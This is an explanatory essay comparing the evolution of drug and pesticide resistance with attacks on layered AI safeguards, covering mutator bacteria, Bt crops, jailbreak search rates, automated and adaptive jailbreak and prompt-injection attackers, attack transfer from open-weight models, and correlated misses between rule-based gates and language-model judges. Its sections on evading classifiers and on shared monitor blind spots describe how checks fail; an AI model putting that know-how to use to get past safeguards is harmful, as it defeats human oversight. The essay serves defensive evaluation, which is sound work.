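Plants that make only one toxin help moths evolve resistance to both toxins in a two-toxin plant. Moths that resist the single toxin can feed and breed on the one-toxin plants, so their descendants become common. When these descendants move to a two-toxin plant, only the other toxin can still kill them. A moth resistant to one toxin can also mate with a moth resistant to the other and have offspring that carry both resistance genes.

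The failure probably came sooner than it would in most fields because the moths started with high frequencies of resistance. But farmers have often grown single-toxin and two-toxin crops at the same time. American farmers grew both kinds of cotton from 2003 until about 2010, and Indian farmers grew both from 2006. Australia instead replaced its single-toxin cotton with a two-toxin variety in 2004 and 2005.

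### Missed doses

When a patient misses a dose, the drug's concentration falls. At high concentrations, neither ordinary cells nor resistant mutants can grow. At very low concentrations both can, though the mutants often grow more slowly because of their resistance. The drug holds back ordinary cells but not mutants at concentrations between these, a range called the mutant selection window. Each missed dose can bring the concentration down into this window, and the next dose raises it back through the window.

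Missing one drug of a combination is usually worse than missing all of them on the same day, because the remaining drugs keep selecting for resistance to themselves. Drug makers can prevent this by putting several drugs into one tablet, so the patient takes all or none. Health workers often watch tuberculosis patients swallow their drugs. Neither measure corrects a mismatch in half-lives, so a patient who misses combined tablets for several days may still end up with only the longest-lasting drug in their body.

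Resistance is most likely when a patient takes some doses and misses others. A patient who takes none has plenty of virus or bacteria, but there is no drug to select for resistance. If a patient takes every dose, few pathogens are left to mutate. The number of missed doses that carries the most risk depends on the drug, and it differs between classes of HIV drug.

Efavirenz and nevirapine are non-nucleoside reverse transcriptase inhibitors, which block the enzyme HIV uses to copy its genes into DNA. A single mutation can make the virus highly resistant to them while barely slowing its growth. The mutant therefore has an advantage over the original virus even at low drug concentrations, and resistance is common among patients who miss many doses. Those who take nearly all their doses face less risk, because the other drugs in the regimen keep the virus from multiplying.

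Protease inhibitors block a different enzyme, which the virus needs to mature. Resistance to them usually takes several mutations, each of which gives limited protection and may slow the virus. When patients took the older protease inhibitors without ritonavir, mutants had an advantage mainly at fairly high drug levels. Resistance was therefore most common in patients who took most but not all of their doses.

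Ritonavir changed this pattern by slowing the body's removal of protease inhibitors, which keeps their concentration high enough between doses to suppress viruses with only one or two of the mutations. If the patient stops taking the drugs, the concentration falls through the risky range fairly quickly. Treatment can still fail in patients who miss many doses, but the virus often remains sensitive to the protease inhibitor, so the same drug can work again once they resume taking it.

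### Cells that mutate faster

Low concentrations are especially risky when some cells mutate faster than the rest. Bacteria with defective DNA repair, known as mutators, mutate 10 to 1,000 times as fast as normal and can make up as much as 30% of a natural population. *Mutators can drive the evolution of multi-resistance to antibiotics* (Gifford, Berríos-Caro and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a minority of mutators could overcome a combination of rifampicin and nalidixic acid, antibiotics with different targets.

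They started with populations of *E. coli* in which mutators made up 0%, 6%, 10% or 30% of the cells. They doubled the antibiotic concentrations daily for six days, so that ordinary bacteria could keep growing until the fifth day. The delay resembles the time a drug can take to reach an effective concentration in the body. Missed doses can also let bacteria grow at low concentrations.

Populations without mutators never became resistant to both drugs under the combination. Of the populations that had mutators and received antibiotics, 23% to 62% became resistant to both, depending on the conditions. The team sequenced 29 doubly resistant strains from the combination treatment, and all had mutations in the targets of both drugs. Most also had mutations affecting efflux pumps, but a simulation without any pumps or shared mutations gave similar results. The bacteria could become resistant to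 both drugs by acquiring two separate mutations, one after the other.

Mutators weaken the multiplication argument even without cross-resistance. The mutators in the experiment mutated 80 times as fast as normal. If they make up 10% of the cells, the average rate for each resistance mutation is about 9 times normal. Both mutations occur in the same division 80 × 80 = 6,400 times as often in a mutator as in an ordinary cell, so the average rate for the pair is about 640 times normal. That is eight times the rate found by multiplying the two averages, which is about 79 times normal. A cell that already has one resistance mutation is more likely to be a mutator, and so more likely to gain another.

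Soyano and colleagues mention a similar effect in tumors, where chromosomal instability and mutations in the gene *TP53* can raise the mutation rate and so make several kinds of resistance more likely to occur together.

The combination still suppressed resistance better overall than either drug alone. Double resistance appeared more often under single drugs, because mutators spread along with the first resistance mutation and then produced the second. But doubly resistant bacteria took over the population only under the combination, because bacteria facing a single drug needed only one of the mutations. In further simulations, populations without mutators also developed double resistance fairly often if they exceeded about 57 billion cells, far more than most infections contain.

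### Combinations that do no better

Gifford and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on whether drug combinations prevent resistance is mixed. Combinations have done no better than one drug in some settings, such as the hospital trials that Angst and colleagues reviewed. In earlier modeling of chronic myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, that Bozic and colleagues cite, combining three of the targeted drugs then available had no advantage over combining two, because of cross-resistance.

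Two-toxin crops also depend on favorable conditions. *Evolution of Asian Corn Borer Resistance to Bt Toxins* notes that few selection experiments have tested toxins both singly and in combination, and that earlier ones focused on ideal or nearly ideal scenarios. It says these crops last longer when, among other conditions, there is no cross-resistance, no single-toxin crops grow nearby, each toxin alone kills nearly all susceptible insects, and enough ordinary plants grow nearby for susceptible insects to survive. The surviving insects can mate with resistant ones, which helps if an insect needs two copies of a resistance gene to survive. This benefit depends on sexual reproduction and has no direct counterpart in most infections.

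In some cancers, killing as many cells as possible may be a mistake. Sensitive cells compete with resistant ones for space and nutrients, so removing them can let the resistant cells grow faster. Soyano and colleagues describe an experiment on mice with human breast tumors, in which researchers adjusted the doses to keep some sensitive cells alive. These mice lived longer than mice given maximum doses, and alternating two drugs helped more than combining them. Soyano and colleagues regard such competition as a hypothesis in metastatic breast cancer, and it matters mainly when a cure is out of reach.

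### Testing the three conditions

The three conditions can be restated as questions that experiments can answer, for drugs or for AI safeguards:

- Independent mechanisms: Does a change that defeats one layer defeat another more often than multiplying their separate failure rates would predict? Testers can expose the same population to each layer separately and compare what survives, as Palmer and colleagues did.
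- Simultaneous application: Is there a time or place in which an attacker or pathogen faces only one working layer and can learn or adapt there? Testers can compare a setting where all the layers always act together with one where single layers are also in use, as in the broccoli experiment.
- Adherence: How often does a layer drop out in ordinary use, and which layers keep working when it does? Testers can measure actual use, then remove layers in the same pattern and see whether resistance develops.

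## Is the search for a jailbreak like the evolution of resistance?

Someone looking for a jailbreak tries many variants of a request and keeps the ones that get past the safeguards, much as a drug leaves alive the bacteria it cannot kill. How similar the two processes are determines which lessons from drug treatment apply to AI.

### Attempts and mutations

The expected number of resistant cells in an infection is the number of cells times the share that resist the drug. Similarly, if an attacker makes n attempts and each has a probability q of producing a working jailbreak, the expected number of jailbreaks is n × q. The chance of finding at least one is about 1 − e^(−nq).

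In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, high-risk vulnerabilities occurred about once in 198,000 attempts on the cascade and once in 53,000 on the older system. Both rates happen to be close to the 1 in 10⁵ that Kerantzas and Jacobs use for resistance to a tuberculosis drug. But severe tuberculosis involves at least 10⁸ bacteria, far more than the number of attempts in any of these tests. A developer can also limit attempts by closing accounts, whereas a doctor cannot limit how many bacteria a patient already has.

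The bigger difference is that mutations arise whether or not they help, while a skilled attacker chooses attempts that are likely to work. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this skill adds. A team at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by experts. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

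| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The experts succeeded about 12 times as often per attempt as random search against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini, mainly because they concentrated on a few effective components. They did best in the same domains as random search. So on these two models, expertise acted much like a higher mutation rate.

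The test left out attackers who revise a prompt after seeing the model's response. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI attacker a fixed number of queries to a model. The attacker succeeded more often when it could refine its attack between queries than when it made independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew. For such an attacker, q tends to rise during the search, so multiplying n by the success rate of the first few attempts gives too low an estimate.

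Learning from refusals seems to matter most against strong safeguards. AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the two models with automated attacks, using 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of them. Adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes, while fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked.

### Automated attackers

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated search by the British government's AI Security Institute. The search received no information except whether the safeguard had blocked each input. It found universal jailbreaks for two of the strongest classifier systems in use:

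- Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, with about 660,000 queries costing $330
- OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, with about 800,000 queries costing $210

Random search failed completely, even against basic classifiers. Human testers had earlier spent more than 3,700 hours on Constitutional Classifiers and found only one fully successful attack.

At these prices, a query costs about a twentieth of a cent or less, so money hardly limits the number of attempts, though expertise still does. The institute spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The institute also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban.

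AI systems have begun to supply some of that expertise. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The algorithms need access to a model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for models such as Claude or ChatGPT. But some algorithms developed on three open models also worked against a different, larger model trained to resist attack.

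OpenAI trained its own attacker model, GPT-Red, with about as much computing power as it uses for the final stage of training its main models. According to Wallace and colleagues, this is the largest safety training run any developer has published. GPT-Red specializes in prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page, email or file to trick an AI system that reads it. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that, in a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack GPT-Red would not consider. GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, but its main published results concern prompt injection, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

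### Sharing and transmission

Resistant strains pass from patient to patient, and plasmids carry resistance genes between bacteria, so resistance reaches places where it did not evolve. Jailbreaks spread similarly when the person who finds one shares it and everyone else can use it. The relevant number of attempts is therefore the total across all attackers who share what they find.

Timm and colleagues took most of their 67 components from published papers, code repositories and online communities. They usually adapted what they found, because developers patch prompts that circulate widely, but the underlying method often still works in a new prompt. In this respect, sharing jailbreaks is more like the transfer of a resistance gene into a new bacterium than the spread of an entire strain.

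A jailbreak found on one model can also work on another. CyberScoop's September 2026 interview *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on leading commercial systems. Anyone can download an open-weight model and try millions of prompts on it without the commercial developer noticing, so limits on accounts do not restrict this part of the search.

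Not every attack transfers between models. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Many worked less well on those models because GPT-Red had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. In earlier training against a single model, it had often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

### Loss of ability as a fitness cost

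Biologists say a resistance mutation has a fitness cost when it also slows growth. Jailbreaks can have a similar drawback. If an attacker disguises a request heavily enough to get it past the safeguards, the model may have trouble answering it well.

Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss for two attacks that disguise requests. They gave Claude Opus 4 the GPQA Diamond test, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

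The gap between 32.3% and 49% suggests that the loss of ability depends on the disguise, so developers can't count on attackers getting poor answers. Attackers can look for a disguise that weakens the model less. Cunningham and colleagues draw this conclusion too, and expect new attacks to preserve more of the model's ability.

Four months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger test. The Anthropic team applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and measured the models' accuracy on five sets of harmless science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, when allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on all five sets than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

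The loss was greater on questions that required reasoning. Across the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond but by 12% on a biology test that mainly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. An attacker who needs help with a complex project may therefore lose more performance than one who needs a fact.

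Most of the 28 jailbreaks could not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Some elaborate disguises evaded them 52% to 92% of the time but lowered the model's accuracy by about a third. The method from UK AISI was the exception. On the three models with these classifiers, it evaded them on 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts and lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Versions that evaded the classifier more often did not lower accuracy more.

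Attackers may also be able to recover some of the lost ability. In UK AISI's test of Constitutional Classifiers, the jailbreak's answers at first scored an average of 25.5% for correct technical detail. The average rose to 68% after the researchers made basic changes to how they asked the questions. Similarly, a second mutation in bacteria can restore growth that a resistance mutation had slowed.

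Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on a loss of ability when arguing that a model is safe to release. Bozic and colleagues' cancer model supports similar caution, since slower growth of resistant cells barely helped the patients.

Fitness costs have another benefit in medicine. When a patient stops taking a drug, sensitive bacteria may outgrow resistant ones, and resistance becomes rarer. Jailbreaks do not compete in this way, so an attacker can save one in a file and use it a year later, provided the safeguard has not changed.

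### One success may be enough

A single resistant cell does little harm unless it multiplies. In a formula from Nyhoegen and colleagues, the chance that treatment succeeds is e^(−pM), where M is the average number of resistant mutants and p is each one's chance of taking hold. If M is 0.1 and p is 1%, treatment has a 99.9% chance of success.

A harmful answer can do damage without multiplying. If one jailbreak gives the attacker everything they need, p is 1, and with the same M the defense succeeds only 90% of the time. So when a single answer could do serious harm, a safeguard must prevent nearly every jailbreak.

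But many harmful projects require more than one answer. Someone trying to make a weapon would probably have many questions, and a jailbreak that works on only one of them may be of little use, which would make it more like a mutant that dies out.

### Attackers can change models

An attacker refused by one model can try another company's, whereas bacteria in a treated patient cannot choose a different drug. Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search with their tools would cost an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way, if it exists, would probably cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that overall security depends heavily on the weakest of the leading models that attackers can reach.

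Similarly, in the broccoli experiment, one-toxin plants helped moths evolve resistance to two-toxin plants. But the moths still had to survive on the two-toxin plants afterwards, whereas an attacker who gets the answer from a poorly guarded model doesn't need to return to the well-guarded one.

A strong stack therefore prevents harm mainly when the model behind it can give help that less guarded models cannot. The attacker must then choose between a weaker model that answers freely and a stronger one they have to jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues found that the strongest models lose little ability under attack, which makes jailbreaking them more attractive than it used to be.

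### Safeguards can change too

A drug's chemical structure stays the same while bacteria evolve. Doctors can switch to another drug, but they cannot modify the one they have. Developers, however, can retrain a safeguard as soon as they learn of an attack.

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. To address the government's concerns, the company trained a new classifier against a jailbreak that Amazon had reported. The classifier blocked this jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, according to the Miami Herald, but it also mistakenly flagged routine coding requests more often. The controls lasted 18 days, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

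Retraining can also work against attacks that developers have not seen yet. OpenAI used GPT-Red's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6. To test whether the training carried over, Wallace and colleagues withheld GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some entire types of task from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, a large improvement that still leaves many attacks working. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

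When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender together, the attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy and rose again when the attacker found a new one. This resembles a parasite and its host evolving together more than bacteria evolving against a fixed drug.

New versions do not always resist jailbreaks better in every domain. Timm and colleagues' experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they found about as many or more on Grok 4.5.

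### Do layers help against an intelligent attacker?

One objection to defense in depth is that an intelligent attacker can cause layers that would otherwise fail separately to fail together. Two safety systems in a factory may rarely break down on the same day by chance, but an attacker who knows about both can look for a way to disable them together. A skilled attacker may also get past several weak layers with little extra effort, in which case a developer would do better to spend the same money on one strong layer.

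The usual reply is that even correlated layers make an attack more expensive. Suppose that an attempt gets past the first layer with probability q, and that an attempt which does so gets past the second with probability r. The attacker then needs an average of

1 / (q × r)

attempts, so the second layer multiplies the work by 1/r. If q is one in 1,000, the first layer alone takes 1,000 attempts to beat. An independent second layer of equal strength raises this to a million. If the layers are so strongly correlated that half of the attempts that beat the first also beat the second, the number is 2,000.

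The extra work can stop less skilled attackers. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, also from FAR.AI, reports that conventional attacks never succeeded against a defense that combined input filters, refusal training and output filters, although a more specialized attack did. UK AISI points out that Constitutional Classifiers are meant to resist people with less skill, less time and fewer queries than its own researchers had.

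The reply is weaker against a well-funded attacker. Doubling the number of attempts would have added about $330 to the cost of UK AISI's search. The extra attempts would matter more if they led the developer to notice the attacker, or if beating the second layer took new expertise.

The objection also affects the calculation, because r depends on the attacker. A developer may find that few ordinary jailbreaks beat both layers, but an attacker who designs prompts to beat both can push r toward 1. A low r measured on ordinary attacks is therefore good evidence about attackers who reuse known jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence about those who study the defenses.

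## How often do two safeguards miss the same attack?

The value of a second safeguard depends on how often it also misses the attacks that get past the first. Researchers have measured how often failures overlap in computer programs, in checks on AI agents and in language models that grade answers. These studies used fixed sets of inputs, so no attacker was adapting to the defenses.

### The joint miss rate

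Suppose one layer misses a share p₁ of the attacks and another misses a share p₂. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term, p₁p₂, is the joint miss rate if the two layers miss attacks independently. The second term adjusts for overlap. To find ρ, testers record a 1 for each attack a layer misses and a 0 for each it catches, then calculate the ordinary correlation between the two layers' lists. ρ is 0 if the misses are independent, 1 if both layers miss exactly the same attacks, and negative if each layer tends to catch what the other misses. The square root is the product of the two lists' standard deviations.

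If each layer misses 10% of attacks independently, both miss 1%. If the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.4, that adds 0.4 × 0.09, or 3.6 percentage points, so both miss 4.6%. An attack that beats the first layer then has a 46% chance of beating the second, instead of 10%.

The same correlation does more damage when the layers are better, as the table shows for two equally good layers.

| Each layer misses | Both miss if ρ = 0 | Both miss if ρ = 0.1 | Both miss if ρ = 0.4 |
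|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.41% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.04% |

If a developer cuts each layer's miss rate tenfold, the joint miss rate falls a hundredfold when the misses are independent, but only about tenfold when ρ is 0.4. The same is true of drug combinations when one rare mutation confers resistance to both drugs.

When two layers have equal miss rates, ρ equals Palmer and colleagues' overlap score for cancer drugs. If two safeguards each missed 10% of attacks and overlapped as little as the R-CHOP drugs, with a score of 0.016, they would both miss 1.14% of attacks.

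### Attacks that are hard for every layer

Two layers can have correlated misses even if they share no flaw, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of all attacks are hard and half are easy. Each layer misses a random 20% of the hard attacks and none of the easy ones, so each misses 10% overall. If their misses were independent, both layers would miss 1% of all attacks. But both layers miss 20% × 20% = 4% of the hard attacks, which is 2% of all attacks. Any attack that beats the first layer must be hard, so its chance of beating the second is 20%, not 10%.

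Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general rule at NASA for computer programs written separately to do the same job. Let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. If two programs come from randomly chosen programmers, the chance that both fail on the same input is

(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

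The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero, and the programs fail independently, only if every input is equally hard. In the example with hard and easy attacks, θ is 0.2 for the hard half and 0 for the easy half. Its average is 0.1 and its variance is 0.01, so both safeguards miss 0.1² + 0.01 = 0.02, or 2%, of attacks.

Even very reliable programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real programs, so they used a plausible hypothetical case. About 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. A typical program fails on one input in 5,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail more than 100,000 times less often than one program. Because some inputs are harder than others, it fails only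 about 100 times less often. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

The correlation caused by differences in attack difficulty also depends on the test set. The two layers in the example have a ρ of 0 if the testers use only hard attacks, 0.11 if half the attacks are easy, and 0.18 if nine in ten are easy. In the last case the joint miss rate is 0.4%, but an attacker who sends only hard attacks will get 4% of them past both layers. A measured ρ therefore describes a pair of safeguards on a particular mix of attacks.

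Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the programs all came from the same population of programmers, so an input that was hard for one was hard for the rest. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extended the model to programs developed by deliberately different methods and showed that this makes simultaneous failures less likely, because an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. In an extreme case, one layer misses 20% of the first half of the attacks and none of the second, while the other layer does the reverse. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but they never miss the same attack, whereas two independent layers with the same miss rates would both miss 1% of attacks.

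### Programs written separately

Independence mattered to software engineers because of N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program without consulting one another. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Some critical systems used a simpler form. On the Airbus A310, for example, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed.

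Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the task. Knight and Leveson accepted 27 programs, each of which had passed 200 random tests, and ran them all on another million.

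Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

The programmers made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but sometimes wrong when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Using programmers from two universities did not help much, because all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed appeared in programs from both.

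Some advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and had not originally claimed that N-version programming never works. They had argued that engineers who assume that versions fail independently will overestimate the method's reliability, and that a system may need more versions than the theory suggests.

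Forty years later, AI coding agents produced a similar result. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same missile problem to agents built on models from several companies, working in three programming languages. They accepted 48 programs and ran them on a million tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometric error: they computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them.

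Majority voting among three programs still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in a million tests for a single program to an average of 131 for a group of three. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed more than 10,000 times. Discarding that program, without any voting, would have cut the single-program average to about 173.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much shared failures reduce the benefit of voting among programs, using 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

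These experiments show that people or models working separately can make the same mistakes. The percentages do not apply directly to safeguards, because a vote goes wrong when most of the programs fail, while an attack gets through layered safeguards only when every layer misses it.

### Rules and language-model judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how often two AI safeguards miss the same attack. It covers agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as running commands or changing files. A developer can add a gate that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks the dangerous ones, such as deleting a company's database or publishing a password.

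Yang tested two types of gate on 1,119 actions, 560 of which a gate should block. The first was a layer of 174 rules, each matching a particular pattern in the action's text. The second was a judge, a general-purpose language model that reads each action and outputs a decision to allow it, warn about it, block it or refer it to a human. Yang tested four judges, three of them Claude models and the fourth GPT-5.5.

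The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 harmful actions, and one of the Claude judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.4% of the actions, and they both missed 1.3%, or 7 actions. Two Claude judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43.

To compare stacks of different sizes, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers. If n independent layers each miss a share g of attacks, together they miss gⁿ. Solving for n gives

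n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For two layers, g is the square root of p₁p₂. For the two Claude judges, n is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. So a developer who runs both gets the protection of about 1.3 independent judges.

The table gives Yang's results for several stacks. The percentages above count a referral to a human as a catch, but the table counts it as a miss because a stack may have no human reviewer.

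| Stack | Harmful actions that every layer missed, out of 560 | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 27 to 53 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.5 |
| Four judges | 19 | 1.7 |
| Rules and one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| Rules and four judges | 2 | 2.8 |

The rules combined with any one judge missed fewer harmful actions than all four judges together. When Yang added the rules to the four judges, the rules caught 17 of the 19 actions that all the judges had missed.

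Using judges from different companies helped little. Pairs that included GPT-5.5 did slightly better than pairs of Claude models, but Yang collected GPT-5.5's answers under different conditions. A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, overlapped with the other judges about as much as the Claude models did with one another.

The number of equivalent layers, n, can mislead when the layers differ greatly in quality. Two layers can never jointly miss more than the better one misses alone, so n can be well above 1 even when every attack that gets past the better layer also gets past the weaker one. For example, one crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions. Paired with a judge, it would have an n of at least 1.8 even with complete overlap, so its actual n of more than 1.9 is only weak evidence of independence. For the pairs in the table, this minimum is mostly below 1.1 and never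 above 1.17.

Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges but could not statistically rule out a moderate one, so the study does not establish that they are independent. The difference between the two types of pair is clear only when Yang combines three collections of actions, all from the project that developed the rules. The developers had tuned the rules on one collection and added rules after seeing failures on another.

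Every layer missed most of the 558 risky code snippets from a different team. The misses of the rules and a judge had been close to independent on the main data, but on these snippets they were about halfway between independence and complete overlap. The misses of two judges overlapped more than that on both sets.

No attacker adapted to the gates in any of these tests. Someone who knew the rules could write a harmful action that matches none of them, and then only the judge could catch it. An earlier study of jailbreak defenses included an attacker who adapted. Yang reports that its correlations, from 0.30 to 0.75, were similar to those between the judges.

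The tests also leave out refusal training. A model's refusals and most classifiers both depend on how a language model interprets the text, so the overlap between their misses may be closer to that of two judges than to that of rules and a judge. Yang's results make this plausible but do not measure it.

### Why accuracy alone is a poor guide

Developers usually report how well each safeguard works alone. But adding a safeguard helps only if it catches attacks that all the existing ones miss, and its overall miss rate does not show how many of those attacks it catches.

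Yang measured this by starting with three judges and adding a fourth layer. Yang did this for each of the four ways to choose three judges out of four and added up the extra catches, so some actions count more than once. Referrals again count as misses in the table.

| Added layer | Share it misses alone | Extra harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
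| Rules with an added set for cloud computing | 11.1% | 86 |
| Crude list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the fourth judge were about equally accurate alone, but the rules caught almost four times as many of the actions that the other judges had missed. If referring an action to a human counts as catching it, the gap narrows to 31 against 21, largely because GPT-5.5 often refers actions, so the sets of judges that include it leave few misses for another layer to catch.

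The rules for cloud computing improved the rule layer by a fifth on its own but did not improve the full stack. Nearly all the additional harmful actions they caught came from one collection, and all four judges already caught those. Someone looking only at the rule layer's miss rate would have thought the change worthwhile. By contrast, the crude list missed most harmful actions but caught a few that the judges missed.

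A layer with independent misses can also be of limited use if it misses too much. On the cloud-focused collection, the original rules missed 53% of harmful actions, so even if their misses were fully independent of a judge's, they would stop only about half of what the judge let through. A developer needs a layer that works differently from the others and is reasonably good at catching the relevant attacks. The surest way to check is to test the whole stack.

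### Errors that language models share

Other researchers have found similar overlap between language models on tasks unrelated to safety. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it.

Each model was wrong on about a third of the items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item in 1,000. But all nine were wrong on 51 items. Even when all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9% of the time.

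Kohli used a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth,

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄),

where k is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ̄, so no number of further judges with the same correlation could bring the panel above about 2.6 votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

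This formula measures how much information a vote contains, while Yang's measures how often every layer fails. The two give similar results for Kohli's panel. Applying Yang's formula to the 5.1% of items that all nine models got wrong gives about 2.6 equivalent layers.

Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation, which averaged 0.39 for those pairs and 0.44 for models from the same company. The most correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike. The panel was also worth about two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses to a prompt.

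Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that a panel of people would be worth roughly twice as many votes as the models.

Results vary with the models and the task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so the ten count as about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

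Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had found the same pattern in a much larger set of models. When two of 71 models from one public leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models from the same company.

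This is weaker evidence about safeguards, because it concerns which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, not how often they are wrong on the same question. But if safeguards follow the pattern that Hossain and colleagues found, replacing every classifier with a more capable language model would lower each safeguard's miss rate and make their misses overlap more. The stack would then improve by less than the separate miss rates suggest.

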